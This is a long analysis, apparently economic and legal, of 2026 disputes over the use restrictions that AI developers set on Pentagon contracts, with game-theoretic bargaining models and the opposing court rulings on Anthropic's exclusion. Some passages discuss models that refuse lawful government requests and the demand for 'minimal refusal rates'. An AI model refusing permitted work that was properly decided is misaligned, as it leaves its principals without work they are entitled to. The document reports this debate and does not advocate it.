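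By 1 May the Pentagon had cleared OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection for classified work. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle to the list and reports that the announcement promised "lawful operational use". Its guess that the other companies accepted OpenAI's terms may be wrong. LB.ua's *Пентагон уклав угоди із сімома технокомпаніями для використання їхнього ШІ* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report, describes an agreement that requires respect for constitutional rights and civil liberties, and human oversight whenever AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission. So at least one signatory apparently got wording that resembles Anthropic's demands.

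Nvidia and Reflection complicate the competition further because they work on open models, which customers can run and modify themselves. The developer of an open model can write limits into the licence but can't filter requests when customers run the model themselves. If an open model were good enough, the government would always have a permissive alternative. As of May, Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot.

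The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents from the Pentagon, many heavily redacted. They show that the four agreements of July 2025 covered much more than access to software. All four developers agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and join simulated exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and plans. A developer that holds out for limits on use may lose these briefings and its advisory role as well as the revenue, so it risks losing more than the value of the contract.

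OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets the company's engineers work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about their limits because, as of 8 September, the government had released only OpenAI's agreement for classified networks.

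Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that one version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it.

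If OpenAI's account is right, a developer could turn down a Pentagon demand in private and still get the contract. That would count against the idea that officials punished every refusal. It would also mean the rivals held out on some points in private.

### Who decides what the limits mean

OpenAI's amended terms on surveillance look at least as strict as Anthropic's limit. They refer to domestic surveillance in general, while Anthropic's limit covers only mass surveillance, and they address purchased data, which was Amodei's main worry. But Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that the system produces while doing another task. The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", may also tie the ban to the government's own reading of those laws.

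The weapons terms differ more in substance. Anthropic's limit covers every fully autonomous weapon, while OpenAI's contract covers only those for which law or policy already requires human control. The Pentagon writes much of that policy. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites as dated January 2023, but the surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives without dates.

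OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the model on cloud servers, with filters that it can update, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. OpenAI seems too confident about this, since a weapon with a reliable connection could get its instructions from a remote model. The filters might still let OpenAI block some forbidden uses as someone attempts them.

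Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. In Tillipman's view, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system during an operation. But OpenAI's filters could also interrupt an operation, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the block would stand if a filter stopped a lawful use. Altman told employees that they don't get to make operational decisions, and he hoped the government would tolerate the filters because the models were good.

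Leaving the interpretation to the government may have limited what OpenAI lost by conceding. It could tell users that it had kept the same red lines as Anthropic, and tell the Pentagon that it allowed all lawful uses. In the example, such wording might reduce a developer's loss from 50 to 20. Amodei tried to raise that loss again, at least within Anthropic, by calling the contract "80% safety theater" in his leaked memo. The boycott and the quick amendment suggest that many users weren't fully convinced either.

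Small questions of definition can matter a lot under such terms. When OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies wouldn't use its services, it already had a $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command, according to Poulson. An OpenAI board member previously led both Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the announcement, but users who read it might have expected it to rule out such work.

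### A Chicago model of competing AI firms

Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, of the University of Chicago, and Polborn, of Vanderbilt, take a less favourable view of competition than Demsetz did. Their 2026 paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.

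Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, which is highly valuable, while spending on safety slows it down but reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm, whichever one caused it. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

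When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gets 100 if all goes well, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 400. The expected value of winning is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50. But a firm that drops out while a rival wins can expect −0.3 × 400 = −120, so it would rather be the winner.

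The critical number of firms also determines the effect of giving each firm more resources. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, but in a crowded market they make AGI more dangerous.

The model supports the idea that competition makes rivals less cautious, and that this gets worse as their number grows. It does not directly predict what happens to use restrictions, because it has no government customer, price or contract terms. More importantly, the firms in the model fear a catastrophe that would hurt them too, whereas the harms of surveillance or a badly aimed weapon fall mainly on other people. A developer selling to the Pentagon therefore has less self-interest in restraint.

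UChicago Harris (2026) explains that if one firm convincingly commits itself to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. But when Anthropic made a very convincing commitment in February, OpenAI signed a deal within hours. OpenAI then added limits, but it appears to have done so more because of pressure from its users and employees than because the race felt less urgent. In procurement, a developer that commits to its limits can leave more government work for its competitors.

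Economists also disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that additional ones make the players less reckless (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*). The levels of risky activity that can be an equilibrium depend only on the most reckless player. This result is closer to Altman's worry about xAI than to any general rule about crowded markets.

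In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either pattern can last when it is in between. The contract game has the same three outcomes, depending on the size of the loss from dropping a restriction. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secret contract terms probably have a similar effect, since a developer may lose the work before it learns that a rival has dropped the restriction.

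### The prediction that Anthropic would give in

In March 2026 Takshashila Institution's *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* predicted that the company would make peace with the Pentagon. It argued that government work is a lucrative and dependable market, which Anthropic would find painful to leave to OpenAI and xAI. It also argued that no private company can dictate terms to the state's security establishment for long, because the state has a monopoly on violence.

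Anthropic had not given in by late November and was still fighting in court. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to rehear the company's case.

The first reason now looks weak. Anthropic's commercial sales grew so fast that the company could do without the Pentagon, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. An AI company with weaker sales might have behaved as the article predicted. The second reason is harder to dismiss, because one designation remains in force and "sooner or later" sets no deadline. But so far the government has used its power to keep Anthropic out rather than to force it to supply an unrestricted model.

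Competition may even have reduced the pressure on Anthropic to change its terms, because the Pentagon no longer needed Anthropic's agreement once other developers could do the classified work. In the example, a developer that loses 50 by dropping its restriction would rather stay out than accept an unrestricted contract at a price of 70. The government is content with the permissive rival, so neither side has a reason to reopen talks until Anthropic has a model its rivals can't match. Its cybersecurity model, Mythos, may already be one.

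## Whether the government acts as one player

The models above give the government a single set of payoffs and have it make one choice at a time. In 2026, however, parts of the government often wanted different things. In April, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. At about the same time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

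A developer has more to predict when the branches and departments of a government act separately, since a judge may cancel what a cabinet secretary orders. The developer may also find an ally in one department while it fights another.

### A threat that a judge can cancel

In the running example, whose figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year, a developer that drops its restriction at the fixed price ends up with −20. If the government excludes it, it ends up with −50. Suppose a court may strike the exclusion down. The government would still be free not to buy, so winning in court leaves the developer with 0. If $s$ is the chance that the exclusion survives, the developer gives in only when:

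$$-20 > -50s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > 40\%$$

This assumes that the court rules at once. If it takes longer, an interim order can matter more than the final judgment. Suppose the ruling takes six months and the contract lasts a year. If the exclusion applies in the meantime, the developer loses 25 before the ruling. That is more than the 20 it would lose by giving in, so it gives in even if it is certain to win. If the court suspends the exclusion during the case, the developer can lose at most 25, and it gives in only when $s$ is above 80%.

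Judge Lin blocked most of the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so that designation has applied since March.

The government can also improve its odds by relying on more than one law. Suppose two designations each have an independent 30% chance of surviving in court. A developer facing only one refuses, because its chance of surviving is below the 40% threshold. If the developer faces both, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$, so it gives in. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer draws the same lesson from the real cases, that the government "only had to win once", although those cases were not independent because they arose from the same events.

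### Law as a commitment device

Courts that limit a government's power to carry out threats can also make its promises more credible. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about seventeenth-century England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend, often failed to repay on time and dismissed judges who displeased them. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and soon lost the power to remove judges at will. Lenders then had more reason to expect repayment, and government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

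War with France also made the Crown want to borrow more, so the growth in debt doesn't prove the point by itself. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high for decades after the revolution. Lenders may have waited to see whether the new limits would hold.

William Landes and Richard Posner had given a more cynical version in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975). They argued that interest groups will pay politicians more for a law if they expect judges to enforce it after those politicians have left office. On this view, politicians tolerate independent judges partly because judicial independence makes political favours more valuable.

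A developer can benefit in the same way. In the running example, the government gains 30 by ignoring the restriction for a year. If it could get 20 a year from a rival, it keeps its promise only when its discount factor is at least 0.75. If there is also a one-in-five chance that a court would make it pay 50 in damages, its expected gain falls to 20 and the threshold to about 0.67. If the chance is three in five, the government gains nothing by breaking its promise, even if it expects never to deal with the developer again.

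US courts sometimes hold the government to its bargains. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court found the government liable after Congress overrode accounting terms that regulators had promised to savings institutions. Anthropic would have had more trouble winning damages, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and so might never have learned of a breach.

### Two rulings on one dispute

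By late September, two federal courts had ruled on Hegseth's designations and reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last act in the statute's list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The designation |
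| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Remedy | Permanent injunction | None |

Much of the difference came from the wording of the statutes. Under Section 3252, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage a military system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacking. She thought Anthropic's open insistence on its contract terms had nothing to do with sabotage.

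Section 4713 covers manipulation by anyone. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the statute's list show that Congress meant hostile acts. The National Law Review explains that the majority disagreed because a person can manipulate something without bad intent. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he held that the supplier's motive did not affect whether the law applied.

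The judges also drew different conclusions from Claude's refusals of some government requests and from the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Lin looked for evidence of sabotage and found none. She relied partly on the fact that the Pentagon tests each new version of a model with prompts that resemble real tasks and decides when to install it. Testing addresses the fear of sabotage better than the fear of refusal, because nobody can test every request a commander might make in a war. The appeals court's worry about refusal is therefore harder to dismiss, but it applies to any model that a developer has trained to refuse requests.

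Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. The company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to installed models. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and the appeals court found that Anthropic had a fair chance to object afterwards. The court treated any procedural failings as harmless because an earlier response "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on Anthropic's petition. That defence is awkward because, if nothing Anthropic said could have changed the outcome, Hegseth had already made up his mind, and Lin took signs of a predetermined decision as evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext.

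Lin also objected that Michael wrote the Section 3252 risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules give that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Separating the two jobs is useful in bargaining because outsiders can more easily believe an assessment by someone with no stake in the talks, and a negotiator who doesn't control the assessment can't use it as a threat.

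The courts disagreed most sharply about speech. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term, while Lin held that officials were retaliating for public criticism. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until after the talks became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons the company's risk had grown. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have "quietly made a deal" once they had punished the company in public.

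Under Lin's reasoning, the publicity that makes an official's ultimatum believable also gives a judge evidence of retaliation. Courts may therefore detect retaliation mostly when officials publicize it.

Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

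The government's win in Washington has mattered more to defence contractors. After the August ruling, Mondaq advised them to revisit decisions they had made because of the designation. After the September ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* told them to treat the surviving order as an active compliance requirement.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

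According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different dangers.

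The California ruling has critics too. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, agrees with Lin that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he says she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point about the Pentagon's own systems, but it does little to justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic.

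Both rulings can stand because each court reviewed a different order under a different statute. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under Section 4713, so Lin could not have struck down that exclusion. The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's wider measures, which looked much more like punishment than the exclusion alone did.

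The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the ruling from Washington. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the dispute.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. It also says the majority ignored the law's notice requirements, contradicted earlier due-process decisions and overlooked evidence of retaliation. According to Foretek, the administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Morse predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings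 that favoured the executive. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision.

Landes argued in 1971 that two sides go to trial when each is too optimistic about winning, because they then can't agree on what a settlement is worth. With one win each and a rehearing request pending, both Anthropic and the government have some reason for optimism.

### Allies and opponents in the same government

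Trump addressed the February ban to every federal agency, but they responded differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nine agencies, including the Pentagon and the Treasury, had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Five more, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken steps that the court did not consider final. Anthropic conceded that another four, including the Federal Reserve Board, had not taken part.

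Mythos gave agencies a reason to return to Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials on the model before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access to it. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Mythos to defend computer systems. Ten days later Amodei had the White House meeting, which Anthropic described to the court as "productive and constructive". Around that time, news outlets reported that the president's budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model.

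Useful products can win a developer allies within the government, but those allies may not be able to help. Suppose excluding the developer does 10 units of harm to the Pentagon and another 60 to civilian agencies through lost services. A single decision-maker would count all 70, but the defence secretary may count only the Pentagon's 10, and the civilian agencies have no obvious way to pay him to change his mind. They can appeal to the president, but in this case he had ordered the ban himself.

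The White House also addressed the Pentagon's worry with a general rule. In June, a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without government approval if the armed forces depend on it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The rule covers suppliers whether or not they accepted every Pentagon term. It weakens the argument that only excluding a vendor can protect the military from harmful updates, but it does not address refusals that a developer has already trained into a model.

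Dealing with several agencies can also hurt a developer. From 12 to 30 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The ostensible reason for the controls was cybersecurity, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's two limits.

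Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Corruption* (1993) why several officials can be worse for a firm than one. Suppose a project is worth between 0 and 100 to a firm, with every value equally likely, and officials don't know the exact figure. If one official controls approval, that official does best by demanding a concession worth 50. If the project needs separate approvals from two officials who don't coordinate, each demands about 33. The total rises to 67, and the firm abandons the project two-thirds of the time instead of half. The officials also do worse, collecting about 22 between them on average instead of 25.

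The June controls put Anthropic in a similar position, although they were not a demand for a concession. Even if it settled with the Pentagon, it would still have to satisfy Commerce. The comparison with England after 1688 also fails here. Parliament and the judges could block the Crown, which protected lenders, but a federal department that can impose a new restriction by itself gives a developer another opponent.

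On 27 October, two weeks after asking for a rehearing, Anthropic agreed to supply civilian agencies at a discount. Lin's injunction had blocked Trump's ban, and Hegseth's surviving exclusion covers the Pentagon's work. Anthropic could therefore sell to one part of the government while suing another. The discount can't win back the Pentagon's business, but each agency that comes to rely on Claude has a reason to object if someone tries to extend the exclusion.

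### A contract clause negotiated in public

GSA bargained differently over its standard AI clause, as one buyer negotiating with a whole industry. By June, objections from companies had led GSA to narrow the licence in the March draft from "any lawful Government purpose" to the purposes of each contract. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA received more than 75 further comments over the summer and changed the text again.

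| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias | No "partisan or ideological judgments" in the model | Reasonable efforts to give factual answers |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Subcontractors covered | Depends on their role | Only those that handle government data |
| Checks on subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |

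The final clause seems to have dropped the general right to any lawful use, since FedScoop's account of it doesn't mention one. The clause overrides conflicting vendor policies, but a developer's ban on mass surveillance would conflict only with a term that permits mass surveillance, so the ban can probably still apply unless the agency's own contract removes it. In its January memo, the Pentagon tells its buyers to remove such limits, so two parts of the same government now start from different terms.

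The changes look like a trade. GSA gave up demands that were expensive for companies, and it capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning a system at 25% of the order when the government terminates for cause. In return, it got a stronger right to stop using a model and notice within seven days of changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or performance. A buyer that can leave at any time has less need to control everything the supplier does. This is roughly what Coase's argument predicts, although GSA and the companies traded contract terms instead of adjusting the price.

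GSA also had more reason to compromise than the Pentagon did, because its clause applied to the whole market, while the Pentagon's ultimatum was to a single company. In the running example, a government that loses one developer can get 60 from a permissive rival, but it gets nothing if its terms drive every developer away.

Public comment also makes it easier for developers to resist together. A developer that holds out alone in a private negotiation may lose the contract to a rival, but it loses almost nothing by filing a comment. Because the comments are public, each company can see what the others have asked for.

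Comments are cheap talk, however, so GSA can't be sure which companies would walk away. Well-organised companies are also likely to file more comments than the people whose data the systems will process. Stigler would have expected the final terms to favour the industry, and on liability and subcontractors they mostly do.

GSA can still go back on these concessions because it issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy it can withdraw without a formal rulemaking. Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that formal procedures restrain agencies by slowing them down and alerting the groups a change would hurt. GSA plans to write the clause into its regulations later, after another round of public comment. Until then, GSA's need to keep its suppliers is a developer's main assurance that the licence will stay narrow.

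## Which equilibria the models predict for government purchases of AI

A developer that refuses a government's terms has to predict how officials will respond and whether a judge will overturn that response. A short game can combine these steps with a fixed price, a rival supplier and the threat of exclusion. It uses the same invented figures as before, in millions of dollars a year.

### The combined game

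1. The government demands unrestricted use at a price of 70.
2. The developer accepts or refuses.
3. After a refusal, the government takes the restricted deal, buys elsewhere or excludes the developer.
4. If the government excludes the developer, a court lets the exclusion stand with probability $p$.

Let $w$ be the government's payoff from buying elsewhere. If the court strikes down the exclusion, the government still buys elsewhere and the developer gets 0.

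| Outcome | Government's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts | 60 | −20 |
| Developer refuses, government takes the restricted deal | 30 | 30 |
| Developer refuses, government buys elsewhere | $w$ | 0 |
| Developer refuses, government excludes it | $w - 10p$ | $-50p$ |

Solving the game backwards starts with the government's reply to a refusal. Exclusion is never its best choice, because an exclusion that stands lowers the government's payoff by 10. The government therefore takes the restricted deal if $w$ is below 30 and buys elsewhere if $w$ is above 30. The developer refuses, because it gets 30 from the restricted deal and 0 if the government buys elsewhere, and both are better than the −20 it would get by accepting.

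This simple version predicts that a dispute over use limits will end in a restricted contract or a change of supplier. It leaves out whatever led the Pentagon to go further.

### When exclusion is sure to follow a refusal

Now suppose the developer is certain that the government will exclude it. Accepting gives it −20 and refusing −50$p$ on average, so, as in the earlier court example, it accepts only if $p$ is above 0.4. If refusing in public also earns the developer 15 in reputation, whatever the court decides, the threshold is higher:

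$$-20 > 15 - 50p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.7$$

When $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.7, officials who overlook the gain in reputation will wrongly expect the developer to give in. The earlier pair of designations falls in this range, with a 51% chance that at least one survives, so the developer would yield in private but refuse in public.

A developer may also lose business before any court rules. Gamereactor's *Defense contractors move to drop Anthropic AI after Trump ban*, which summarises a Reuters report, says contracting lawyers expected firms dependent on the Pentagon to comply quickly with the order, although its legality was in doubt. If the lost business lowers the developer's payoff by 10 even when it wins in court, the thresholds fall to 0.25 without the gain in reputation and about 0.63 with it.

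The value of $p$ depends on the statute. Under the 2018 law, the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, as Steptoe explains. The statute Judge Lin considered requires a hostile motive, which the government would struggle to show for most American developers. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, according to ETV Bharat.

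Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The game supports this concern, because if the ruling raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer gives in even though a public refusal would earn it 15.

A rehearing could have the opposite effect. Judge Henderson wrote in dissent that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If the full court agreed, $p$ would be close to zero for a developer that states its limits openly, so developers would have a good reason to write their limits into contracts before signing.

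### What makes exclusion the government's best reply

The developer can be sure of exclusion only if the government has a reason to carry it out. Suppose first that the exclusion is certain to survive in court. If the government has no other supplier, excluding the developer leaves it 40 worse off than its best alternative would. If a rival's system is worth 35 to the government, the loss is only 10. The following table gives the conditions under which each of the earlier explanations would make exclusion worthwhile.

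| Reason to exclude | Condition with no other supplier | Condition with a rival worth 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Later developers are watching | At least two of them give in | At least one gives in |
| Officials have publicly promised to exclude | Breaking the promise costs more than 40 | Breaking it costs more than 10 |
| Officials want to weaken or punish the company | This is worth more than 40 | This is worth more than 10 |
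| Officials fear a failure that would cost 1,000 | The yearly chance is above 4% | The yearly chance is above about 3.3% |

The last row assumes, as before, that contractors' products would still carry 30% of the risk if the government merely bought elsewhere.

A good rival thus reduces what the government loses by excluding a developer. It also gives officials less to gain from frightening later developers, because they can already get much of what they want elsewhere. With the rival, each developer's surrender is worth 25 to the government instead of 30.

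A phase-out further reduces the government's loss from excluding the developer. Suppose a rival needs six months to get ready, after which its system will be worth 60 a year. A government that makes no announcement and switches when the rival is ready gets 15 from the developer's restricted system and 30 from the rival's, for a total of 45. A government that announces an exclusion immediately but keeps using the developer's system for six months gets 40. The exclusion lowers its payoff by only 5 that year, provided the developer keeps serving it.

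The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude worked somewhat like this. A source quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* said Pentagon staff used Claude "throughout the whole period of the controversy". In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the switch would take more than a month just to begin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Officials who expected a quick replacement would have underestimated how much excluding Anthropic would hurt them.

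Public commitment is the easiest of these explanations to document. When Hegseth announced the designation, he wrote, "This decision is final," according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). He had already decided to exclude Anthropic by then, so the statement can't explain that decision and could only make a later reversal more embarrassing. If a public commitment pushed the government to act, it was more likely his earlier ultimatum.

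### Five possible outcomes

The game has different solutions depending on how much a developer dislikes dropping its restriction. Let $L$ be that loss and $R$ the reputation it gains by refusing in public. Accepting gives the developer $30 - L$. If exclusion is certain to follow a refusal, it accepts when:

$$L < 30 + 50p - R$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $R = 15$, a developer accepts if its loss is below 40. With $p = 0.9$ and no gain in reputation, it accepts if its loss is below 75.

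If the price is negotiable, the developer can keep its restrictions by accepting a lower price, provided it would lose more from removing them than the 30 the government would gain. The price must also have room to fall far enough to offset any threat. Anthropic's offer to civilian agencies at $1 each would have left almost no room for such a discount. Each party also needs to know roughly how much the restrictions matter to the other, or they may miss a deal that would help both.

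If every developer's loss is below the threshold, all of them accept terms that allow any lawful use. In this pooling equilibrium, the government can't tell willing suppliers from those that gave in to pressure. Developers may also expect different things from similar terms. Several of the companies that signed classified agreements in May said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

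A separating equilibrium occurs when some developers have losses below the threshold and others have losses above it. With a threshold of 40, a developer that would lose 20 by accepting the government's terms accepts, and one that would lose 50 refuses. The government buys from the first, and the second sells to customers who share its concerns or don't need the uses it forbids. This arrangement lasts only if the second developer has enough other business.

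Suppliers could also divide the work by task. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, and he said the Pentagon did not use it for war, for its supply chain or for "those things that they refuse to do". His answer does not rule out other uses, although the department had announced in October that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

Costly exclusion and litigation require a government with a reason to exclude and a developer whose loss is above the threshold. This outcome can occur when the two sides disagree about how the courts will rule. Suppose officials think $p$ is 0.8, the developer thinks it is 0.5, and a public refusal is worth 15 in reputation. Officials calculate that the developer would get −25 from refusing, so they expect it to accept −20. The developer expects −10 from refusing, so it refuses. Each side reasons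 correctly from its own estimate, and a prompt court ruling could have corrected whichever estimate was wrong.

The parties can also keep working together under informal limits if each expects future business to be worth more than a breach, which is Telser's condition. The Pentagon's first contracts with Anthropic partly depended on this condition, because the company could not check whether the military obeyed its bans.

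The White House has been building a different informal relationship with developers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies met officials on 3 December to discuss a voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. Auditors can help the government detect when a developer breaks a promise, but the measures CNA describes would not help a developer find out how the military uses its model. The accord therefore does little to make limits on use self-enforcing.

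### Open-weight and in-house models

The government could also get its unrestricted system from an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that if a government holds the weights, no vendor can take away its control by changing policy or going bankrupt.

The government would probably give up some capability in return. Grogan wrote in March that open models had already reached the frontier, but in June the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026) that they were considerably behind the best proprietary models, though improving at a reasonable pace. The Pentagon's choices fit Cowen's description better, since Maven's users moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, which are also proprietary.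 Grogan adds that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China. The Pentagon would presumably find it hard to put those on its classified networks. Nvidia's Nemotron is an American alternative and, according to TechSpot, the focus of the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

Suppose unrestricted use of a frontier model is worth 130, running an open model costs the government 50, and the open model's weaknesses reduce its value by $c$. The government then gets:

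$$130 - 50 - c = 80 - c$$

The open model beats the restricted deal if $c$ is below 50. It beats the permissive rival, which is worth 60, only if $c$ is below 20. The loss will vary by task. A weaker model may be good enough to sort documents but may not be good enough to defend a network against attackers with better models.

An open model also weakens the bargaining position of developers that hold out together. If every developer insists on the restriction and there is no open model, the government has no alternative and accepts the restricted deal. An open model worth 40 gives it the option of turning them all down.

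A less confrontational option is for the government to buy the restricted system and run an open model only for the forbidden uses. If this costs 10 and recovers 20 of the 30 in value that the government loses to the restriction, the government gets 40 and the developer keeps its 30, so both do better than under exclusion. This arrangement would satisfy a developer that doesn't want to take part in surveillance, but not one that wants to prevent it. It would also put a weaker model into autonomous weapons, although Amodei's main objection was that even the best models were too unreliable for them.

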